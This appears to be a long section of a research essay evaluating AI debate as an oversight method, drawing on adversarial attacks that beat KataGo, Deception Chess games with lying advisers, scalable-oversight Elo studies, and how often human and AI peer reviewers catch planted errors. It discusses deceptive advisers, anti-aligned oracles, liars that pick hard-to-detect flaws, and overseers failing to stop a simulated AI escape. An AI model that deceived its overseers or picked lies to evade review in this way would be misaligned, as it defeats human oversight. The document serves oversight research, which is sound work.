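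Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the kind that KataGo and similar programs use.

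| Defense | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a place where the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. The other attackers in the table all used some version of the ring.

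The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that had won 81% of its games won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. Pelrine could copy the attack on the transformer, but could make the two-stone trick work only when KataGo was barely searching, and one of the newer ring attacks only after many failures.

Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent that evaluates positions exactly as it does. Both sides can learn the same wrong way of judging a ring, and neither is likely to try the moves that would expose the error. The transformer's weakness appeared early in training and didn't appear to shrink as the program got stronger. This is bad news for debate, which relies on self-play to produce opponents that can find flaws.

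In other games too, results among a fixed group of players don't tell us how any of them would do against an opponent that had studied its weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of the highest-rated Street Fighter agents from several two-player training methods, one from each. A program trained to exploit these agents learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. None of the agents was close to a Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports that in the card game, agents that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against a trained exploiter, though each agent faced only one training run.

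Most of the Go attacks stop working on small boards. The ring attacks and the two-stone trick won only on boards of about 11 by 11 or larger, although the passing trick beat KataGo without search on every board size tested. KataGo's lead developer considers the 8 by 8 game tentatively solved, so KataGo may play close to optimally there when it searches. A debate with very few possible statements might be equally safe, but a debate in ordinary language has far more possible moves than Go on a full-sized board.

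### Two copies of one debater

In AI debate, both sides are normally copies of the same system, so they are equally strong. The Elo formula therefore predicts that each side will win half the time, and a win is not evidence that the winner is the better debater. If one side wins more often anyway, something other than skill must be helping it. We want that to be the truth of its answer, but it could also be the speaking order or the judge's bias.

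In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest side won 74.4% of the time under the harsher rule, which counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar. That win rate corresponds to an advantage of about 185 Elo points from having the true answer. If the advantages from truth and skill simply add up, a liar who was 185 points stronger would win half the time. When the truth helps less, the debaters have to be more closely matched for the honest side to remain the favorite.

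Speaking order also mattered in that experiment. Under the harsher rule, the honest side won 81.5% of the time when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. When the judge saw four pixels instead of six, these figures fell to 68.4% and 51.0%, so the honest side had almost no advantage when it went first. Irving and colleagues explain that the second player can always ignore the first player's moves and use whatever plan would have won going first. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the order changed the result by only about three percentage points.

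Researchers have suggested several ways to offset any advantage from speaking order. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or they could debate twice with the order reversed, which would double the judge's work. In Go, the second player gets 6.5 extra points, called komi, to make up for the advantage of going first. Debate could do the same, but judges would have to give scores.

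Matching the debaters doesn't remove the weaknesses they share. Suppose two copies of KataGo debate whether one of those rings is safe. Alice says that it is. Bob runs the same network, gets the same estimate of over 99%, and raises no objection. The judge accepts Alice's claim, and the user gets a wrong answer that a beginner might have questioned. Neither copy lied, so this isn't a counterexample to the refutation claim.

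The Go attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo, while in self-play both debaters keep learning, which favors debate. If Alice finds a lie that works, Bob can learn to answer it, and in Go, defending against a known attack took little training. The judge may not have this protection. In the digit experiment, the judge stayed fixed while the debaters searched for moves that would convince it, roughly as KataGo did while the attackers searched for moves that would beat it.

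### Forgetting how to refute

Self-play can also cycle. For example, honest debaters might forget how to catch a lie, lose to a liar and have to relearn the skill. Irving and colleagues know of no theory showing that self-play should converge to optimal play. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such cycles among the known problems of self-play, along with agents adapting too closely to their own weaknesses.

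A developer couldn't detect this from the win rate, because two copies of a system each win about half their debates whether or not they can still catch a lie. The developer would have to test the debaters against an opponent known to be lying.

The usual remedy is to train against a varied pool of opponents, including versions from earlier in training. The first AlphaGo did this, although its successors managed without it. The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go suggest that such a pool can prevent forgetting. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and each new version could usually still beat all earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still included games from every earlier round.

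A developer of debate could likewise keep some practiced liars and have the debaters face them regularly. But this kind of training can weaken ordinary performance. After the nine rounds, KataGo was 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go, so it would score about 35% against the original version. Debaters would also learn to counter only the lies those liars tell, and new attackers could still beat the final version of KataGo.

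### When nobody finds a flaw

A debater often wins because the opponent couldn't find anything wrong. How much this proves depends on how good the opponent is at finding flaws. In the talk slides *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) develops his black swan example. Alice says there are no black swans, because otherwise Bob could find one. Bob answers that he can't find one, but that this doesn't make him confident that none exist. Alice tells the judge to trust her, since Bob is really smart and could certainly have found one.

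In the idealized theory Alice should win, because Bob has unlimited computing power and would have produced a black swan if there were one. A real Bob may have missed one. To calculate how much difference this makes, suppose that half of all arguments like Alice's contain a flaw, and that Bob never reports a flaw that isn't there.

| Share of flaws that Bob finds | Chance that Alice's argument is flawed if Bob finds nothing |
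|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

If Bob finds one flaw in ten, his silence should lower the judge's estimate of the chance of a flaw only slightly, from 50% to 47%.

Bob can sometimes argue that his failure to find a swan proves little, because the world is big and swans are small, so he could easily have missed one. But Irving points out that often no such argument is available, and the judge has to know how capable Bob is. Using self-play to make Bob equal to Alice "doesn't seem strong enough" to Irving, because both may be bad at finding swans.

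Bob's general record isn't a safe guide either. KataGo finds the flaws in almost any human's play, but it regularly misses the danger to a ring. A judge who trusted it because of its rating when it reported no flaw would be using the first row of the table when the last row was closer to the truth. The share of flaws that Bob finds has to be measured separately for each kind of flaw, which is impossible for kinds that nobody has discovered.

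Irving considered three ways to teach a system how much it can conclude from its own failed searches, but had no complete solution. One is to train it on easy problems with known answers and hope that what it learns carries over to hard ones. He calls this sketchy. Another is to search for a set time, record a prediction, and then search for twice as long to check it. This works only for flaws that the longer search can find. The debaters could also argue about whether a flaw would be findable, but that would not account for how strong the searcher is.

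*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) fits his point about the refuter's strength. In its experiment, one model proposed answers to programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, and the critic made no measurable difference. The judges in those two pairings also checked the answers less often when they had a critic's opinion to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result is what we'd expect if a critic helps only when it can see something the judge can't.

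### Elo ratings for judges and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) fitted Elo ratings to four games in which one language model tries to oversee another. One game was debate. In the other three, a model tried to spot the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, find a deliberate flaw in a computer program, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. Each model got one rating as the overseer and another as the opponent. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent, which wins when the judge picks the wrong side.

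The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. On the fourth, neither rating changed much with ability. Engels and colleagues find the result promising because it suggests that a good judge may stay effective when the debaters are extremely persuasive.

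The flat line is weaker evidence for the refutation claim, because the ratings compare judges with debaters, while the claim compares a liar with the opponent who tries to refute the lie. When a more capable model debates both sides, it is better at defending the false answer and also better at attacking it. These improvements can cancel out, and Engels and colleagues say they expected the flat line for this sort of reason.

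They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 points more capable than the first overseer. They allowed for a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain fails if any link does. Their estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the flawed programs and 9.4% for the escape story. Debate's rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses will be right half the time. The other rates are much lower, but a model that plays at random almost never wins those games.

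The strongest model they tested was a version of GPT-4o, and each set had only 20 questions. They told the models to argue for an assigned side but didn't train them to win. In Go, researchers found KataGo's weakness only after training a program specifically to beat it. To test the refutation claim with Elo, researchers would have to rate each model separately on defending true answers and on defending false ones. They would also have to train some of the models at length to win with false answers.

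## The advice: chess players counselled by liars

The novice in the Go example can wait until the game is over and count the points, but someone who asks an AI system which policy to adopt has to decide before seeing the result, and may never see it. Researchers can test this harder task in chess without changing the rules of the game. A weak player chooses each move using advice from stronger advisers, some of whom are lying, and learns only afterwards whether the advice was good.

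### A proposal with chess oracles

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed using machine learning to create chess advisers called oracles, which are AI systems that can affect the world only by sending messages. Each player is randomly given either a friendly oracle, whose goal is for the player to win, or an anti-aligned one, whose goal is for the player to lose. Both are far better at chess than the player, who knows the odds of getting each kind but not which kind they have. An anti-aligned oracle is likely enough that always obeying the oracle would be worse than always ignoring it.

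At first the player would also be an AI, so that training could run through millions of games. It would pick a move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle had suggested. This would show researchers how often the player took the advice. They would then look for the chance of a friendly oracle below which the player ignored all advice. A cutoff of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%.

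A lying oracle has to find moves that look good to a person but fail several moves later, because the player would soon ignore an oracle that recommended terrible moves. It therefore needs to understand people as well as chess. It also has to give some good advice to earn trust, but too much could leave the player in a position they can win without further help. The friendly oracle may have trouble persuading the player, because the best move can look bizarre to a person and a liar can copy anything the friendly oracle says to defend it.

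Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when an oracle can prove that it is friendly. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A lying oracle has no reason to do the same, because the most it could then do with the player's trust is keep the player from the small prize. Finding the great prize therefore proves that the oracle is friendly.

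Now suppose that one door hides a trap, which goes off only if the player opens that door second. The trap does more harm than the great prize does good, so a liar will give away the great prize to lead the player into it. Good advice at the start therefore no longer proves that the adviser is honest. Chess seems closer to this version, since one blunder can lose a game after twenty good moves.

In one variant of the proposal, a friendly oracle and an anti-aligned oracle debate in front of the player. Miller and colleagues compare this to AI safety via debate.

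### Two games with human liars

Yudkowsky later suggested an experiment with people in all the roles, to test whether a chess player plays better with advice from three experts when two of them are lying. He wanted to know whether people could use AI systems to solve alignment if they couldn't trust the answers. Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, worked out rules in a post called "Lying to chess players for alignment" and organized two games in 2023. The advisers and the player talked in an online chat while the player played against a chess program.

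| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | One honest, two lying, rated roughly 1500–1600 | One honest, two lying, rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, probably 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time used | About 2.5 of 3 hours | Just over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

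Zane, the honest adviser in the first game, described it in *Deception Chess* (2023). The two liars, Adam and Aphyer, started by suggesting good moves. On move 17 Adam suggested a pawn advance that was Alex's first big mistake. Zane hadn't noticed Black's best reply and barely objected. Alex remembered that Adam had suggested it. Later Adam kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad. He explained afterwards that he couldn't back down, because an honest adviser would know the other two were lying and wouldn't let them talk him out of a move.

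Aphyer played the game with the trap. He planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later. He won Alex's trust, and at the end Alex was 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser. But Komodo gave away several pawns, and the game was over before Aphyer could carry out the betrayal. He thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

In the second game, Max made the decisive mistake on move 22. Blake, one of the liars, told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Time was running out, and Max took the rook immediately. White captured his queen on the next move. Because the refutation was only one move long, even a beginner with a minute to spare could have checked it.

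Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying, but he hadn't realized there were two liars. When Zane told him, Max correctly named the other one with 90% confidence. Max had lost, though, and the player who won had trusted a liar.

Two games show very little, because one win and one loss are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. By the Elo formula, Alex alone would have scored about 9% against an opponent 400 points stronger, so his win suggests that the advice helped. But the ratings were rough guesses, Komodo played badly, and neither player played the same opponent without advice. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, recommends comparing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Zane organized the two games but went no further.

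Alex said that judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of good moves himself, which fits Leike's view that evaluation is easier than generation. But Alex could win by picking good moves, whoever suggested them. In AI debate the judge has to pick a debater, and Alex would probably have picked a liar.

### Should the queen go to d5?

One position from the first game shows what Alex could check for himself. Chess players name each square by its column letter and row number. On move 21, Alex, playing White, was deciding whether to put his queen on d3 or d5.

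Zane recommended d5. Aphyer warned that Black might trap the queen there, and said the suggestion was probably Zane's plot to help Black. In fact, Aphyer thought d5 was clearly the best move and had made up the danger. Alex played d3. After the game, a chess engine showed that d3 was best and that Black could have trapped a queen on d5.

Alex could have checked some of this knowing only how the pieces move. A queen on d5 would have stood between Black's pawns on c5 and e5, which other pieces protected, and White's own pawns on c4 and e4 would have blocked both diagonals behind it. A black rook on e6 covered the squares d6 and c6 ahead. The queen could have retreated only straight back down the d column.

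Black could have closed that column in two moves. The bishop goes to e3 with check, the white king steps into the corner, and the bishop moves to d4, directly behind the queen. An adviser could have shown Alex this in one sentence. These moves show that the danger was real, though they don't prove that the queen is lost, since White can capture the bishop and open another way out.

So a short argument against d5 existed, but none of the three advisers gave it. Without it, Alex had to take their word on whether Black could exploit the queen's position and whether the queen would be useful enough on d5 to justify the risk. He had no way to check the accusation that Zane was plotting.

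Alex trusted Aphyer more afterwards, which was reasonable because the warning was correct. But Aphyer was a liar who had told the truth by accident. The refutation claim is about cases where the honest side can see the flaw in a lie, and here the honest adviser recommended a mistake because they were too weak a player to know which move was right.

### A lie with no short refutation

Later in November, Willis wrote both sides of two chess debates and invited forum readers to choose a move (*AI debate*, 2023). The first debate was a fixed exchange of arguments. Of the five readers who stated a preference, three chose the liar's move, including one rated 2100. Willis admitted that the position was a poor choice, because both moves were good and the honest one was only somewhat better.

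One of the two readers who preferred the honest move chose it because the other move looked more like one a person would think of, and guessed that Willis had used a computer to find the better move. Another reader said that once a line went past about three moves, he could only side with whoever was more persuasive.

In the second debate, readers could question both advisers. White had to choose between moving a pawn one square, to h3, or two, to h4. A chess engine put White ahead by the equivalent of two pawns after h3 and behind by the same amount after h4. The liar recommended h4 and said that if Black replied by capturing a pawn, White could win material with a forced series of moves.

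One reader asked both advisers many questions and bluffed about planning to ignore them. He then chose h4, 75% confident in the liar. After seeing the engine's verdict, he followed the line for twelve half-moves (six by each side) and still couldn't see why Black was winning. White came out ahead in material, as the liar had said, but the liar had misrepresented how good the resulting position was. No short sequence of moves would have exposed that lie to this reader.

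Willis's advisers answered the reader's questions but didn't respond to each other. Willis thought that if the reader had asked the honest adviser about the pawn capture, the disagreement would have become clear. In a real debate, the honest adviser could have raised it without being asked. The reader would then have known what the advisers disagreed about, but would still have had to decide which of them was right about a position he couldn't evaluate.

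Chris Land, a chess player and FIDE Master, described how an adviser can deceive without saying anything false, by recommending a weak move, comparing it with even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one. Land sometimes shows students a position and asks which of three moves is best. They choose one and explain why, but overlook a fourth move that gives immediate checkmate. Debate offers some protection against this, because an opponent who sees the missing move has a strong incentive to point it out.

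### Objections to the games

A reader of Zane's proposal pointed out that, given enough time, the advisers could settle each move by playing full games from the current position, as in the Go example. The player would then copy the winner's first move, which would be good even if the winner was a liar.

Zane said this would be against the rules, because the game was meant to model a situation in which nobody could test an alignment plan elsewhere before deciding whether to use it. The reader replied that there was no clear boundary between playing a game out and arguing about it. If one adviser says a move loses a piece, another will naturally answer with the next move, and soon they are playing chess in the chat. Zane agreed this was a problem and suggested limiting the advisers' replies to one another or giving them too little time to get far.

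Both remedies make chess more like a policy question, which nobody can settle by moving pieces, but they also take away the honest adviser's best means of refuting a lie. If the advisers can argue freely, though, success in chess may be weak evidence about subjects where they can't play out their disagreement.

Other readers disagreed about what had gone wrong in the second game. Max had trouble with chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers meant. Zane listed this and the shortage of time as possible reasons to discount the result. One reader objected that confusion and haste were part of the problem the experiment was supposed to model, since people also make basic errors in programming and algebra, and good advisers should prevent them. Another replied that a beginner who kept getting the notation wrong would lose even if all the advisers were honest.

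Zane sided with the second reader on notation, arguing that people deciding what to do about AI may not know which actions will work but do know what result they want. Zane conceded that the time limit was a deliberate part of the design, but thought a longer game would be more realistic. A reader who preferred several games of 20 or 30 minutes was told that advisers need time to explain themselves and the player needs time to evaluate what they say.

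The choice of opponent also affects what a result means. Zane looked for a program that would reliably beat the player but lose to the advisers, and couldn't find one for the first game because Alex and his advisers were too close in strength. A reader suggested also using a weaker opponent. A win would then prove little, but a loss would be much more damning because the player should have won that game alone. Another reader noted that ordinary chess programs don't set traps, so the liars had to talk the player into making a mistake.

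The wider gap in skill worried Zane more. In the second game the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they relied on general principles, and Conor found it harder to justify his advice. One reader concluded that debate fails once the gap is too large, because both sides can appeal to sound principles and the right move depends on details that the weak player can't follow.

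### Language models as chess advisers

The lack of strong advisers who can explain themselves is no longer an obstacle. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a chess network. The combined system plays at an estimated rating of 2697, about the level of a typical grandmaster, and explains its moves. Its explanations include the moves it expects to follow, so a player can try them on a board. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the strength of its play, its accuracy on puzzles and the coherence of its prose, but not whether a weak player could tell its explanations from misleading ones.

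Good advice can also be hard to use. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value for people, because they would have to find a precise sequence of further moves to benefit from it. An honest adviser may therefore do better to recommend a simpler move. Zane wondered about this after the first game, in which a sacrifice Zane believed was winning had only made the others suspicious. But Zane thought it would be very risky to be less than candid for Alex's own good.

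A persuasive explanation can change a choice without improving it. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, gave one language model explanations that another had written for moves in 50 chess puzzles. The explanations raised the share of puzzles in which the model ranked the explained move first by 30 to 50 percentage points, but they did not improve the ranking of the correct move. Much of the increase probably came from the explanations naming the move. But explanations taken from other puzzles made the model less likely to rank the correct move in its top three, in two of the three writing styles tested. Both models were much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

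In the closest recent experiment to Deception Chess, four copies of a language model discussed a set of possible moves and voted on one. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, replaced one of the four with either a liar or an honest but weak player. The liar did far more damage than the weak player, even though the honest agents outnumbered it three to one. Warning the agents that one of them might be lying helped when there was a liar, but when there wasn't, it made their play worse, and honest agents accused one another and sometimes themselves. When Le Mercier and colleagues asked the same model to read the discussions and pick out the liars, it missed most of them.

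People may need to learn the right answers before they can tell which adviser to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their trust in an AI adviser only if they were told the true answers afterwards. Otherwise, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Chess players get some of this feedback during the game, because they soon lose pieces if they follow bad advice, but the judge of a debate about a question with no known answer gets none.

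## The critics: how many errors peer reviewers find

The honest adviser in the first game of Deception Chess wasn't a strong enough player to spot every mistake. Scientific reviewers are usually experts on the subjects of the papers they criticize, and researchers have measured how often they miss errors.

### How a paper gets reviewed

A scientist sends a paper to a journal. The editor, often a scientist in the same field, either rejects it or asks two or three experts to review it. The reviewers work separately and usually anonymously, and each writes a report that lists problems and recommends a decision. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it, or asks the scientist to revise it and respond to the reviewers' reports.

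Large computer science conferences do much the same on a fixed schedule. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe how NeurIPS handled 9,122 papers in 2021. Almost every paper got at least three reviews. Authors had a week to reply before the reviewers discussed the paper, and they could answer further questions after that. The area chair overseeing the reviews recommended a decision, and more senior chairs helped with borderline cases. More than 9,000 people took part, all unpaid.

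| | Peer review | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the evidence | The authors; reviewers often see only the paper | Both debaters, who are copies of one system |
| Who replies | The authors, often only once or twice | Each debater in turn, up to a fixed limit |
| Who decides | An editor or chair, who may be an expert | A judge who can't answer the question unaided |
| What the critic gains by exposing a flaw | Usually nothing | The win |

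A reviewer who spends a weekend checking a proof gets the same reward as one who skims it. On the NeurIPS review form, a confidence rating of 3 out of 5 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. Reviewers also generally assume that the authors did the experiments they describe, and would have trouble telling from the paper alone if the authors hadn't.

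The editor, though, can often recognize a bad objection without the authors' help. Peer review therefore has a less motivated critic and a more knowledgeable judge than debate does. A debater with a reason to look might find many of the errors that reviewers miss, but a less expert judge might not decide as well as an editor.

### Planted errors

Researchers measure how many errors reviewers miss by putting known errors in a paper. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 people who reviewed it for an emergency medicine journal missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

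In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted. Reviewers found two on average. The researchers tested whether hiding the authors' names or requiring signed reports would lead reviewers to find more errors, and neither did.

The largest of these studies also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 reviewers who agreed to read three papers over several months. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper, which described a real randomized trial. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of those added.

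Reviewers were best at noticing biased randomization, where a trial assigns people to its groups unfairly. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Reviewers also differed a lot in how many errors they found. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error. Some reviewers must have been much better than others, or tried much harder. An editor who gets a report with few criticisms therefore can't easily tell whether the paper is good or the reviewer was careless.

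Training made little difference. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a full-day workshop and others worked through a self-teaching package. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the second paper the self-taught group found 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for reviewers without training. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

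These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are, because a reviewer can stop once a paper is clearly bad. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that he had put eight errors into a paper, apparently the one from 1998, and that none of 300 reviewers spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, one of those reviewers, replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more, but the journal didn't accept.

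The training study supports Greenhalgh's point. Untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% recommended rejecting it. Debate is meant to work similarly, since Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one point is refuted. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of finding each of nine errors, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^9, or about 96%.

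But a liar can write a paper that is sound except for one false claim, instead of one with nine errors, and the reviewer's chance of catching that claim is 30%.

### What three reviewers can catch

Most papers have more than one reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding a particular error. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

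1 − 0.7^3 = 0.657

or about 66%. If they all miss the same errors, three reviewers are no better than one, and the probability stays at 30%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 55% chance of finding an easy error and a 5% chance of finding a hard one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is still 30%. Three reviewers would catch 91% of the easy errors but only 14% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. A 90% chance of catching a given hard error would require 45 reviewers.

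Honest mistakes will include some errors that are easier to spot and some that are harder. A liar who knows what reviewers tend to overlook will choose the harder kind, so the 14% detection rate is a better guide to how often reviewers would catch lies than the 53% rate.

The overlap also means that an editor learns less when no reviewer objects. Suppose half of all papers on some subject contain a serious error. If three independent reviewers find nothing wrong with a paper, the chance that it contains such an error falls from 50% to 26%. If all three miss the same errors, the chance falls only to 41%.

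### Whether two committees agree

NeurIPS has twice given a sample of its papers to two separate committees to see whether they would make the same decisions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it in 2021 with more papers, without telling the reviewers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
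|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 26% | 23% |
| The same figure if committees had decided at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 51% |

Leike cited agreement between NeurIPS committees as evidence that evaluation is easier than generation. In 2021 the committees agreed on 77% of papers, but random decisions would have produced agreement on 65%. Most of the agreement was about papers that didn't get in. Of the 679 papers on which the committees agreed, both accepted 99 and both rejected 462, and the authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the reviews.

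Much of the disagreement had nothing to do with errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the chairs responsible for papers on which the committees disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

In some cases, though, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. NeurIPS normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, but it rejected four such papers for flaws it considered fatal. One committee had wanted to highlight one of the four at the conference. The experiment can't show how many flaws both committees missed.

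Cortes and Lawrence corrected reviewers' scores for how harsh or generous each reviewer generally was. They estimate that about half of the remaining variation came from a quality that all reviewers could see in the paper, and the other half from individual reviewers' opinions. They also point out that agreement doesn't make a decision correct, since two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly.

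As a rough check on the decisions, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores didn't predict citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. That is mildly encouraging for debate, where judges need to recognize bad arguments more than rank good ones. The evidence is limited, though, because citations measure influence, and a false result can be influential.

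### AI reviewers

Language models already write many reviews. At ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, a company that detects AI-generated text flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Conferences have also begun official trials. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one at AAAI, a large AI conference, and *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) lists another at NeurIPS 2026.

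In two tests, the best AI reviewers caught just over 70% of planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, and their best system found 71.6% of the errors.

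That is more than twice the rate of the *BMJ* reviewers. But the people and the models read different papers with different errors, and a detection rate depends heavily on how hard the errors are to find. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made a harder one. The models also had no reason to stop after three fatal flaws. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 50 per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct.

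Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did check for false alarms. They put 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the twelve AI reviewers clean copies. The highest detection rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false.

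Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Leading systems were wrong in 30% of these objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Debate might filter out many of the wrong objections, because the other side would have a reason to show that the mathematics was right. A judge who can't follow the mathematics would then have to choose between two experts' accounts.

The share of errors found depended heavily on the system. Given the same one-sentence request for a review, models from three leading companies found 61%, 37% and 12% of the astrophysics errors. A small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews could write a review but found almost no errors, even in machine learning, the field its training reviews came from.

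Litvak's results also directly test whether copies of one model miss the same errors. Running a general-purpose model three times on the same papers turned up no additional errors, so three copies were close to the worst case in the calculation above, in which three reviewers are no better than one. Combining different general-purpose models raised the total to 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised it to 93. A debate between two copies of one model would lack the benefit of combining different models, although a copy trained to attack the other's answers might look harder for errors than one asked for a review.

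All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the preregistered plan and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, the researchers could have run many analyses and reported only the one that worked, and no system pointed this out. An opponent in a debate may know what the other side has left out, but an outside reviewer usually doesn't.

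Citations were the other weak point. A reviewer may need to read an earlier paper to tell whether a new one misrepresents it. In astrophysics, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built to fetch and read the cited papers found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. One of the other systems, an AI agent, could have downloaded the papers but never did.

### Mistakes and lies

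Planted errors resemble honest mistakes more than lies. The researchers spread them over many categories, and nobody defends them when a reviewer objects. The refutation claim is about a liar who chooses what to lie about and can answer criticism. A low detection rate for planted errors is therefore evidence that critics are unreliable, but a high rate doesn't show that they would catch a liar.

Some false statements survive review even though anyone could check them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 cited works that don't exist. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. These citations were easy to refute, since searching for a title takes a few seconds, but the reviewers evidently didn't look. The authors may not have known the citations were false, since AI writing tools often invent references.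 A debater who wins by finding one false statement would have a strong reason to check every reference.

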